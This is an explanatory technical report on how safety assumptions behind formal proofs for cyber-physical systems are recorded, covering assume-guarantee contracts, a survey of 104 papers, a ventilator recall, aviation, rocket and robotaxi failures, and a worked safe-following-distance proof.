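# Deterministic and probabilistic formal methods for safety assumptions in cyber-physical systems

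## Safety assumptions and the guarantees that rest on them

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system exactly and proving that the description has a given property. Computer scientists developed them for hardware and software, and engineers now also apply them to cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Examples include cars with automatic braking, drones and infusion pumps. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term around 2006, and traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's work on automatic anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War.

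Digital chips almost always behave as their logical description specifies, so what an engineer proves about a program's logic usually holds when the program runs. Physical systems are less regular. Tyres wear, sensors drift and other drivers act unpredictably, so a proof that a car is safe applies to the real car only if certain conditions hold for its sensors, its mechanics and the road. These conditions are called safety assumptions. Some engineers write them as fixed bounds, others as probabilities, and many in ordinary prose. With fixed bounds, an engineer may be able to give a deterministic guarantee that the safety property holds in every case the assumptions allow. Probabilities lead to a probabilistic guarantee, which means the property holds with at least a given probability under a stated source of randomness.

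### Two cars on a road

Two cars travel in one lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A person drives the front car, and software drives the rear one, which must never hit the car ahead. The gap it needs follows from simple mechanics, but the calculation depends on several numbers that the software's designers do not control.

One safety assumption is the front car's maximum braking rate. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 m if it brakes at a steady 8 m/s², and in 20 m at 10 m/s². If the designers calculated the gap for 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car has 5 m less room than they planned.

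A reaction delay of half a second uses up 10 m. Designers cannot determine this delay from the program alone because, as Lee points out, C, the most common language for such systems, cannot express how long a computation takes. The timing therefore depends on the chip. Aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for a plane's whole production run, perhaps 50 years, because a newer chip would change the timing and require them to repeat the certification.

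The software also depends on its sensors. If a distance reading can be wrong by 1 m, the true distance may be only 29 m when the sensor reads 30 m. The brakes depend on the road. If ice cuts the rear car's deceleration from 8 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance doubles to 50 m, while the front car may still be on dry tarmac.

Some conditions are easier to overlook. The proof assumes that the gap is large enough at the start, so its guarantee no longer applies if a third car cuts in 5 m ahead. The front car might also hit a stationary lorry and stop far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. A limit on braking does not cover that case, though a designer could easily think it does.

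### From the model to the car

The designers prove something about a model, which consists of a few equations of motion and a rule for when to brake. Lee complains that engineers habitually confuse the model with the physical system, calling a differential equation "the system" and then declaring the system stable. In Lee's view, any definite statement about safety or stability is about a model, and engineers may infer something about the physical object only to the extent that the model is faithful to it.

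Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 research papers, turn that inference into a rule. Four things enter it. The real system is *w* and the environment it meets in operation is *e*; the model is *m*, and *x* stands for whatever the designers used beforehand, such as training data or calibration logs. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and those materials. An operational guarantee G is a claim about the real system in its real environment, and observation must be able to refute it. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*). With ⊨ for "satisfies", the rule is:

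(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

If the model has the property (Ĝ) and the assumption about the model and the world (A) holds, then the deployed system has the property (G). For the two cars, Ĝ might be that the gap in the equations never reaches zero as long as the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and the delay is at most half a second. A is that the real front car and the real delay stay within those limits, and that the equations describe the real motion closely enough. G is that the real rear car does not hit the front car.

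Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it could be true and could be false. They excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because no event could count as a violation.

If the front car brakes at 9 m/s², the assumption about its braking is false, and the rule cannot be used to predict whether the rear car will hit it. There may well be no collision, because the front driver may have braked that hard for only an instant, or the gap may have been longer than the minimum. The assumption is therefore necessary for the proof but not for the car's safety. If the rear car does hit the front one and the proof contains no mistake, at least one assumption must have been false, and investigators can look for which one. A year without collisions does not show that the assumptions held, since they may have been false many times without causing a collision.

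It is doubtful that A ever holds exactly, because any model "necessarily deviates from the real system at least to some extent", according to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). In practice, engineers look for a close enough match between the model and the system, either before or during deployment.

*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a method for the earlier stage, in which experimenters check whether the conditions under which they proved a property also held in the experiment, within stated tolerances. If so, they take the property to carry over without testing it directly. On a test track, this would mean measuring braking, delay and sensor error instead of counting near misses.

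For the later stage, ModelPlex derives a monitor from a proved model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the monitor takes two successive measured states and checks whether the model permits a step from one to the other. If it does, and the earlier state satisfied the proof's starting conditions, the proof's guarantee also holds for the later state. If it does not, the system falls back on a safe action, such as stopping for the ground robots in the 2016 study. The fallback offers less assurance for a car at 20 m/s. By the time the monitor registers braking at 9 m/s², the assumption has already failed. The original proof does not show that the remaining gap is enough, so a second proof about the fallback is needed.

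### Contracts between components

A whole car is usually too complex to verify in a single proof, so engineers divide it into components and attach a contract to each. *Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition of a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is what the component may assume and G is what it must guarantee when A holds. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) traces the idea to a much older technique for verifying hardware and software.

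*Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) gives the exact condition for a component to meet its contract. For every input the assumption allows, and every output the component could then produce, the input and output together must satisfy the guarantee. The contract does not restrict what the component does with inputs outside the assumption. If a braking controller's contract assumes distance estimates accurate to 1 m, and an estimate is off by 3 m, the controller can do anything and still meet its contract.

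*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) works through an emergency-braking system much like the rear car. The perception component guarantees a distance accurate to within a set error. The controller guarantees full braking when that distance falls below a danger threshold, which depends on speed. The actuator guarantees that full braking reduces speed by a given amount. Each guarantee supplies what the next component needs, and a further proof must show that the three guarantees together keep the car from hitting the one ahead.

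In this example, the chain starts with the sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy only if the car in front has a certain minimum width. The laser sensor's guarantee applies only when there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and carries no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three distances, so if the radar and the laser are both within their error limit, the result is too, however wrong the camera is. But no component can guarantee that the car ahead is wide enough or that the air is clear. Contracts can pass such assumptions from one component to the next, but at the edge of the system somebody has to check them against the world. Li and colleagues make the related complaint that contract frameworks treat assumptions as statements to be proved, and pay less attention to them as "interfaces to the inherently informal world".

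### Three ways to write one assumption

A designer could write down the front car's braking in at least three ways:

- The front car brakes normally.
- The front car never brakes at more than 8 m/s².
- The front car brakes at more than 8 m/s² in at most 1 braking in 10,000.

The informal version, which assumes "normal" braking, is how most drivers think, but it is too vague to use in a proof. Two engineers could disagree about whether a recorded braking of 7 m/s² was normal, and neither would be wrong.

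A single reliable measurement of 8.1 m/s² would refute the assumption that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Choosing the bound is difficult. A 2022 IEEE overview quotes a German regulation that lets designers assume vehicles ahead decelerate at no more than 10 m/s². The rear car then has to keep a longer gap than it would with a bound of 8. If a designer chose a still higher bound to allow for racing tyres, the gap would be so long that other drivers would constantly cut in. IEEE 2846, the standard on such assumptions, writes the front vehicle's braking as an inequality with a maximum, β_max, and a 2024 companion document offers guidance on finding the values. According to the IEEE working group on behavioural safety, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

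A single braking above the limit cannot refute the probabilistic version, which allows one in 10,000, or about a thousand in ten million. Nor does this version restrict how far above the limit those brakings can be. It must also specify which brakings it covers, because one in 10,000 of all brakings, most of them gentle ones at traffic lights, is a very different claim from one in 10,000 emergency stops.

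A deterministic bound can depend on a judgement about probability. The standard's limits apply to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the IEEE defines as technically possible "and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Someone has therefore judged how often the behaviour occurs before writing the inequality, but the inequality does not show that judgement. A reader who sees only "at most 8 m/s²" cannot tell whether 8 is a physical limit or a value that drivers exceed once a week.

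### Choice, chance and ignorance

*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) calls a model deterministic if its present state and inputs fix what happens next, and non-deterministic if several next states are possible and the model does not specify which will occur. A random model also assigns a probability to each possibility. Lee describes the difference between non-determinism and probability as one between what is possible and what is likely. In a deterministic model of the road, the front car brakes at exactly 6 m/s² after three seconds. In a non-deterministic model, it may brake at any moment, at any rate up to 8 m/s². In a random model, its braking follows a distribution that the designers have estimated from traffic records.

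In this field, a deterministic guarantee often rests on a non-deterministic model. The proof has to succeed for every choice the model leaves open, so it covers even a front driver who is trying to cause a crash, as long as that driver brakes at less than 8 m/s². Sirjani's *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism* recommends treating people and AI components as sources of open choices, and regards probability as a refinement that engineers can add when they know more. With this approach, designers need no data on how drivers behave within the limit, but the proof must give a braking pattern nobody has ever seen as much weight as an everyday one.

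In writing on language models, the programs behind chatbots, "non-determinism" usually has a second meaning: the same prompt produces different text on different runs. This variation is random and typically arises because the software draws each piece of text from probabilities the model has computed. The newsletter *Computer Things* counts true randomness as only one of five kinds of non-determinism that come up in modelling systems. The two meanings require different evidence of safety. An engineer who treats a language model's output as an open choice must prove the system safe for every text the model could produce, while one who treats it as random can estimate how often bad text occurs but must argue that the frequency will stay the same in use.

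One can also ask whether a probability describes the world or someone's ignorance of it. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, holds that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) makes much the same point about probability. *The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (2018) counts a process as deterministic if an observer could have found out beforehand everything they could learn after it has run. Fetching a database entry passes this test because one can look the entry up first, whereas displaying a random digit fails. The front car's maximum braking force resembles the database entry because a mechanic could measure it, even though the rear car lacks that information. The moment when the front car's driver will next brake is more like the random digit.

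The difference matters for the figure of 1 in 10,000. Suppose one car in 10,000 has racing tyres and a driver who brakes harder than 8 m/s² every time, while all the others stay below that. If all cars brake equally often, the figure is correct for traffic as a whole but useless to a car that spends an hour behind that driver. Frequentists interpret a probability as how often an outcome occurs in many repeated trials, which Lee thinks reasonable for accidents over millions of car trips. Bayesians interpret it as the model builders' uncertainty and revise it as observations come in. After one braking at 9 m/s², a Bayesian designer would want the software to treat another from the same car as likely.

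### The conditions of use

Designers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, to specify where all these assumptions are intended to apply. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists conditions that include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The rear car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight.

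Probabilities can change even when the system stays inside its domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered data and those in which the system is used. It can happen on a dry motorway in daylight if, over some years, more of the cars there have stronger brakes. Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as their example of an assumption that involves all four parts of the transfer rule, since it relates the real system's observations to the data on which the model is based.

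A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and in it a manufacturer has to defend such assumptions to others. Regulators increasingly ask for one. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain and monitor their vehicles in service, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules also require vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).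 This requirement applies to the deployed car, so a proof about a model can show that the car meets it only if the proof's assumptions hold. One of the legal instruments, a draft UN Regulation, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

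## Surveys and incident reports on how assumptions are recorded

Evidence on how engineers record safety assumptions comes mainly from published papers, in which researchers state the conditions of their proofs, and from reports in which investigators describe failed assumptions after a recall or an accident. The papers show what specialists write down when they are trying to be exact. The failure reports cover devices, aircraft and cars in everyday use, but only those in which something went wrong.

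### The survey of 104 papers

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 deal with verification, 36 with controller design and 25 with runtime assurance, in which software checks a system's behaviour during operation and intervenes if necessary. They left out papers with no obvious guarantee, as well as research on security, real-time scheduling and human-machine interaction.

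They coded each paper by hand, looking for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that", and recorded each assumption with the guarantee it supported. They then paraphrased the assumption and tried to write it in symbols. This gave them 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they sorted into four categories.

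| Category | Share of tags | An example for the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations describe the real cars' motion closely enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The front car never brakes at more than 8 m/s² |
| Physical | 18.7% | The reaction delay is at most half a second |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The distance reading is accurate to 1 m |

One assumption can carry several tags, so the percentages are shares of the 637 tags rather than of the 423 assumptions. For instance, a limit on how late a camera's output may arrive counts under both timing and perception. The mathematical properties of the chosen model (35.5%) and how well the model fits the real system (14.3%) make up almost half of the tags. Assumptions about human behaviour and about faults or tampering together make up only about 2%, though the choice of literature probably explains part of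 this low share.

Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the tags. Feasibility (the existence of a valid plan or control action) has 19%, performance 18% and reliability 16%. Only 4% concern recovery from faults. Li and colleagues conclude that most of this research deals with normal conditions and little with what happens after a failure.

### Shares of features and shares of assumptions

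Li and colleagues also noted which elements of formal language each symbolic version needed. "The front car never brakes at more than 8 m/s²" needs a variable and an inequality. If a designer allows one exception in 10,000 brakings, the statement also needs a probability. They recorded 2,299 uses of these elements, more than five per assumption on average. Terms for probability, distributions and statistics make up 14.1% of the uses. Temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" or "within two seconds", accounts for 3.0%, and terms that refer to a learned component account for 1.7%.

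The 14.1% is probability's share of all feature instances, which is much lower than the share of assumptions that are probabilistic. If every assumption in a collection needed six features, one of them a probability, all the assumptions would be probabilistic, but probability would account for only 17% of the feature instances. If the coders marked each feature at most once per assumption, the percentages convert roughly as follows.

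| Language feature | Share of 2,299 instances | Approximate number | Share of 423 assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 13.7% | 315 | 74% |
| Arithmetic | 10.1% | 232 | 55% |
| Probability | 6.7% | 154 | 36% |
| Distribution | 4.0% | 92 | 22% |
| Statistical terms | 3.4% | 78 | 18% |
| Learned component | 1.7% | 39 | 9% |
| Linear temporal logic | 1.6% | 37 | 9% |

On this conversion, at least 36% of the assumptions involve some form of uncertainty, and the share could be as high as 77% if no assumption contains more than one of the three uncertainty features. The counts therefore do not show that probabilistic assumptions are rare. Li and colleagues say uncertainty features appear "fairly often" when they report the numbers, but treat the same 14.1% as a sign of a gap when they interpret them.

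The surveyors also devised the symbols themselves. They translated assumptions stated in English the same way as those already written as formulas. The features show what a formal version would need, but are little evidence of how formal the original was.

### Four findings and what supports them

Li and colleagues found that many guarantees of safety and robustness hold only from certain starting states. Two methods can both be called robust yet cover starting states that do not overlap. They recommend that researchers state whether a guarantee depends on the starting state, describe the set of allowed states and its size, and test how the result changes with that size. Ideally, they write, such guarantees would hold across the operating range, largely regardless of where the system starts. The two cars cannot fully meet this ideal. If the rear car starts 5 m behind at 20 m/s, reacts after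 half a second and brakes no harder than the front car, it cannot avoid a collision when the front car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². The designers can only state which gaps and speeds the proof covers.

Li and colleagues also found that few of the assumptions behind safety guarantees concern sensing or perception, although a safe controller usually depends on accurate measurements. They give one paper as a good example because its proof explicitly requires that at most *k* measurements are missing in any window of *m*. For the rear car, that might mean at most two missing radar readings in any ten. They want other researchers to state similar limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how far the guarantee weakens as the limits are relaxed.

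This finding depends on how the coders used the tag for mathematical properties of the model. Li and colleagues admit that it may have become a catch-all for assumptions that belonged under narrower tags. It makes up about 226 of the 637 tags assigned, compared with 54 for sensing and perception. If a quarter of those 226 really concerned sensing or perception, that category's share would double, from 8.5% to about 17%. Two people independently coded only 10 to 20% of the material, and Li and colleagues do not report how often they agreed.

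The same problem affects the finding on learned components. The two tags for neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, make up about 4% of the total. Researchers usually treat a network like any other smooth function in the model. If the guarantee later fails, readers can't tell from the paper whether a property of the network was responsible. Li and colleagues suggest reporting a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. They also suggest reporting calibration error, the difference between the probabilities a network outputs and how often it is right. Test suites could include versions of a system that differ only in the network.

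Their remaining complaint is that researchers often reduce random variation to a fixed bound, which hides the level of risk. They recommend a standard template with one probability for data collection and another for the system's runs. The feature counts give this complaint little support, since over a third of the assumptions seem to involve a probability. Better evidence would be a count of the fixed bounds used in place of random quantities, and of the papers that justify the bounds they chose.

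All four findings concern published research. Li and colleagues selected papers by keyword and required an explicit guarantee, so they probably included too many papers on modelling and verification and too few on deployed systems. They add that a paper may omit an assumption because of a page limit. An engineer at a car maker might have a long unpublished document on radar errors, or nothing at all, and readers cannot tell which from the survey.

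### The claim that assumptions are mostly informal

Several publications state that assumptions about cyber-physical systems are, in the words of Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), "typically informal and split between deterministic and probabilistic formalisations". Their position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposes three separately certified layers for systems built on language models and cites only the survey for this claim. They add that the split grows worse when one layer is a language model, which is plausible, but the survey did not examine this.

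In the introduction to their survey, Li and colleagues write that most assumptions are informal and fragmented and come from different styles of reasoning, such as deterministic and probabilistic reasoning. They cite as support research on medical devices led by Zhicheng Fu, a computer scientist then at the Illinois Institute of Technology.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2020) write in *UACFinder* that most of the assumptions developers take for granted are too tedious for them to document. An earlier paper, *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2017), makes the more cautious claim that assumptions about the physical environment are "often informally documented, or even left implicit". It cites a 2010 workshop paper by Lui Sha and José Meseguer for that sentence, and Sha is also an author of both papers by Fu.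 A companion paper, *Modeling and Integrating Human Interaction Assumptions*, uses almost the same sentence for assumptions about human behaviour.

Fu's cases are reasonable evidence that some designers of medical devices leave important assumptions unstated, but they do not establish that most do. They also do not support a split between deterministic and probabilistic styles. The 2017 paper on the physical environment uses fixed relations, such as a battery capacity for each temperature, and no probabilities.

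The survey's own results are better evidence for the split, because fixed inequalities and probabilities both appear often in them. But Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 423 assumptions were informal in the original papers, so their data do not show whether that part of the claim is true. Their sample probably makes practice look more formal than it is, because authors who publish a theorem have to state at least some of its conditions.

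In the grant description *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ruchkin writes that engineers "struggle to understand and formalize" assumptions when a learned component is opaque and its data have many dimensions. The description gives no count, and because Ruchkin is also an author of the survey, this statement is not independent confirmation.

### Finding unstated assumptions

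Unstated assumptions are hard to find because there is no written statement to check. Fu and colleagues built a program, UACFinder, that searches a design model for places that may hide them. It flags constants, frequently read or updated variables, and frequently executed sequences of actions. For example, it would flag the 8 in the safe-gap formula in the rear car's software. A domain expert then has to decide whether the constant depends on something in the world, in this case the strength of another car's brakes.

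They chose these places after analysing recalls that they attributed to unstated assumptions. *Study of Software-Related Causes in the FDA Medical Device Recalls* (2017) is part of this line of work. They evaluated the program by running it on a simplified model of treatment for cardiac arrest and asking a medical doctor to review the results. This shows that the program can find some hidden assumptions, but a test with one small model and one reviewer is too limited to show how many it misses. Some assumptions may not appear in a model at all. For example, if the designers of the rear car never considered that a third car might cut in, their model would contain no constant or variable for it.

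### A ventilator recall worked through

The method in Fu and colleagues' 2017 paper makes an assumption part of the model once somebody has identified it. Their main example is a recall of Dräger's Evita V500 and Babylog VN500 ventilators, dated 13 July 2015, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed in Class I, the most serious class. Batteries in an optional power unit ran down much earlier than expected while the indicator still showed enough charge. Even when a battery was empty, the power-failure alarm did not sound, so a patient could have lost oxygen without warning.

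In their model, a controller calculates how long the ventilator's battery will last, treating its capacity as constant, and triggers an alarm when 30 to 35 minutes remain. This assumption is acceptable in a heated hospital room, but a cold battery holds less usable charge, so the controller would overestimate the remaining time and the ventilator could stop before the alarm.

To make the assumption explicit, Fu and colleagues link a system parameter, here the capacity *C*, to conditions in the environment, here the temperature *T*. Each link consists of a condition, the value the parameter takes under it, and a whole number for how strong the influence is, with 1 the strongest. For a battery of 1 ampere-hour, they use:

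- *C* = 1 when *T* is between 15 and 35 °C
- *C* = 1 − 2 × (25 − *T*)/100 when *T* is at least −10 °C but below 15 °C

At 5 °C the capacity is 0.6 ampere-hours. A controller that still assumes 1 ampere-hour would overestimate how long the battery lasts by two-thirds. The method also covers humidity, and dry air lowers the capacity to 0.9 ampere-hours. If two conditions affect the same parameter, the stronger influence determines its value. If they are equally strong, the model uses the worse value.

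An algorithm then converts these links into a statechart, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them, and joins it to the ventilator's statechart. Fu and colleagues chose statecharts because doctors can read them more easily than equations. Another tool translates the result for UPPAAL, a program that checks all the behaviours a timed model allows. They checked whether the low-power alarm always comes before shutdown. This property failed in the original model and held in the one with the added assumptions.

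The model's numbers are rough. Capacity falls abruptly from 1 to about 0.8 just below 15 °C, which doesn't happen in a real battery, and the humidity figures come from recommendations for hearing-aid batteries. The rule for combining conditions can also overestimate capacity. At 5 °C in dry air it gives 0.6, the lower of the values for the two conditions, but if cold and dryness each reduced capacity separately, the result would be 0.54. A proof that relied on 0.6 could then miss a late alarm.

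It is also uncertain whether temperature caused the failures. Fu and colleagues' summary of the recall notice mentions early depletion, a misleading indicator and a missing alarm, but not cold rooms. The notice's title refers to "faulty batteries", which suggests a battery defect at least as strongly as a temperature effect. The example shows how a hidden temperature assumption could make an alarm fail and how a checker could find the problem, but it does not establish that this happened in the recalled ventilators.

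### What the recall totals count

Fu and colleagues describe violated assumptions as "one major cause" of recalls due to software failures, but do not quantify this. They cite US totals for 2006 to 2011 of 5,294 recalls and 1,154,451 adverse events, with 92,600 injuries and 25,800 deaths. These totals do not show what share was due to violated assumptions.

The injury and death figures appear to come from Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013), who analysed the FDA's public databases of recalls and adverse events. They report about 92,600 injuries in 2011 alone, and deaths that add up to about 25,900 over all six years, so quoting the two together as six-year totals understates the injuries.

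Alemzadeh and colleagues counted the recalls that involved computers. They compiled 461 keywords, used them to find about 4,200 possible cases, and read the descriptions. With a further search for software faults, they identified 1,210 computer-related recalls, or 22.9% of the total. They attributed 64.3% of these to software, 14.8% to hardware, 5.8% to batteries and 3.4% to inputs and outputs such as sensors and speakers. The remaining 11.7% did not fit any of these classes.

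None of the classes is specific to assumptions, so a ventilator's miscalculation of its remaining power in a cold room might count as a battery fault or a software fault, depending on how the manufacturer described it. The share due to assumptions could also be higher than 22.9%, because the maker of a device with no computer can also be wrong about how people will use it.

The adverse-event count is an even poorer measure of failed assumptions. It covers reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths associated with all kinds of devices, and Alemzadeh and colleagues classed only 75,267 of them, about 6.5%, as computer-related. They also warn of underreporting and inaccuracies in the database. Their closest remark to Fu's claim, based on examples, is that the makers of many recalled devices had either not identified the hazard or not implemented the safety mechanism correctly. To find the share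 due to assumptions, researchers would have to sample recalls at random and establish which conditions the designers of each device had relied on and whether they had written them down.

### Three failures outside medicine

Accident investigators can examine design documents and recordings, so their reports often show how the designers expressed an assumption and how it failed. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. In *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), Poland's Main Commission for Aircraft Accident Investigation examined the conditions under which the aircraft's software allowed it to brake.

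Ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and put an aircraft's weight on its wheels, are dangerous if they open fully in flight. The software therefore opened them only when there was evidence of a landing, either a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing-gear leg or wheels turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots (133 km/h). Reverse thrust required the weight on both legs. The underlying assumption was that an aircraft on the runway would quickly meet these conditions.

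The crew expected a crosswind and landed fast, with the aircraft tilted to the right. The right-hand wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left-hand wheels about nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then, only one landing gear leg carried weight, and its wheels slid on a film of water instead of spinning up. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only after the left leg touched down, when too little runway remained to stop.

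The commission gave the crew's decisions in changing wind as the cause, and said that the design of the braking systems and insufficient information in the manual had contributed. The designers had recorded their assumption about when the aircraft was on the ground as exact thresholds, and a proof that the software obeyed them would have succeeded. But the thresholds did not reliably show whether the aircraft was on the ground. Formal notation does not protect against this kind of error, although it gives investigators a definite statement to check.

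The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows how engineers can agree on an assumption and still lose sight of it. Fu and colleagues list it among failures caused by implicit assumptions, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) found in *Ariane 5, Flight 501 Failure* that engineers had identified seven variables in the guidance software that might grow too large for a conversion between number formats. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range.

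That reasoning had worked for Ariane 4, where the software came from, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, one of the unprotected values exceeded its limit, and the main unit shut down, as did its backup, which ran the same software. The board found no justification in the source code for the decision and concluded that the volume of project documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so reviewers had no figures to check the assumption against.

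More recently, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

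The assumption that failed was, broadly, that a car would recognise a closed section of freeway and stay out of it. The cars' behaviour does not show how Waymo's engineers had recorded this assumption. They might have required the software to detect every closure at a certain distance, accepted a small rate of misses, or relied on maps and notices to keep cars away. The behaviour also does not show whether they counted closures as part of the operational design domain. If they did, the software had to handle the closure correctly; otherwise, it had to recognise that the car was about to leave its domain, which requires much the same ability to detect cones, signs and police cars.

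Several cars entered the closure, which also matters for any probability an engineer might attach to the assumption. Cars with the same software, facing the same cones, are likely to make the same mistake, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. For cars that each miss one closure in 1,000, the chance that three all miss the same one is one in a billion if their errors are independent, but could be close to one in 1,000 if they are not.

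Incident reports cannot show how often assumptions fail, however many are collected. Investigators start with a failure, so they do not see the A320s that landed normally under the same braking rules, or the unstated assumptions about ventilators that happened to be true. The reports also cannot show whether writing an assumption down makes it less likely to fail, because that would require a comparison with similar projects in which nobody wrote it down. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, but most never come near a freeway closure. The failure rate for its assumption about closures should therefore be based on the number of closures its cars encountered, including those they handled correctly.

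## Deterministic proofs of safety

To prove a deterministic guarantee, designers start from the set of disturbances that their assumptions allow. For the rear car, this set contains every way the front car could brake at up to 8 m/s², including braking that varies from moment to moment. Designers cannot simulate them all, so they look for a region of states that the system can never leave. A state consists of the gap between the cars and their two speeds. If the cars do not touch in any state in the region, and the journey starts inside it, they never collide.

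### The safe-distance formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defined such a region for cars in one lane. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not aim to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by not driving in traffic. The first rule of RSS is not to hit anyone from behind.

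In the worst case for that rule, the front car brakes as hard as the assumption allows. The rear car speeds up for its whole reaction time and then brakes only as hard as its designers can promise. The shortest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*_f² / 2*b*_f

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during it. The rear car brakes at *b*ᵣ or more, and the front car at *b*_f or less.

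Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s and *a* is 2 m/s². The designers promise that the rear car will brake at a rate of at least 4 m/s² and assume that the front car will brake at a rate of at most 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during the reaction time | 10.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s (subtracted) | 25.0 m |
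| Safe gap | 40.4 m |

If the front car can brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 22.2 m and the safe gap rises to about 43.2 m. The safety proof then no longer holds for a rear car that keeps a gap of 40.4 m, even though its software has not changed. In the worst case, the rear car needs 2.8 m more than it has and hits the stationary front car at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). If it held its speed during the reaction time instead of accelerating, it would still stop in time, because it would need a gap of only 37.8 m.

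### Why the car stays in the region

The proof is easier to follow with one new quantity, *h*, the distance that would be left between the cars if both braked to a halt from now on, the front one at 8 m/s² and the rear one at 4 m/s². In metres and seconds,

*h* = gap + *v*_f²/16 − *v*ᵣ²/8

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch proved the RSS rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software and motion. Their proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. In this example, the invariant is that *h* is at least zero and the rear car is still behind the front one. The argument for the braking phase has three steps:

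1. The invariant holds when the rear car starts to brake.
2. It stays true during braking. The gap changes at a rate of *v*_f − *v*ᵣ. Front braking of at most 8 m/s² reduces *v*_f²/16 at a rate of at most *v*_f, and rear braking of at least 4 m/s² reduces *v*ᵣ²/8 at a rate of at least *v*ᵣ. The rate of change of *h* is therefore at least (*v*_f − *v*ᵣ) − *v*_f + *v*ᵣ, which is zero.
3. The cars cannot pass through each other while it holds. If the gap shrank to zero with *h* still at least zero, *v*_f²/16 would have to be at least *v*ᵣ²/8. The front car would then be the faster one, or both would be stationary, so the gap could not shrink any further.

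The last step works because the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. If it were stronger, the cars could collide before stopping even if their stopping points were far apart, and the designers would need a different formula.

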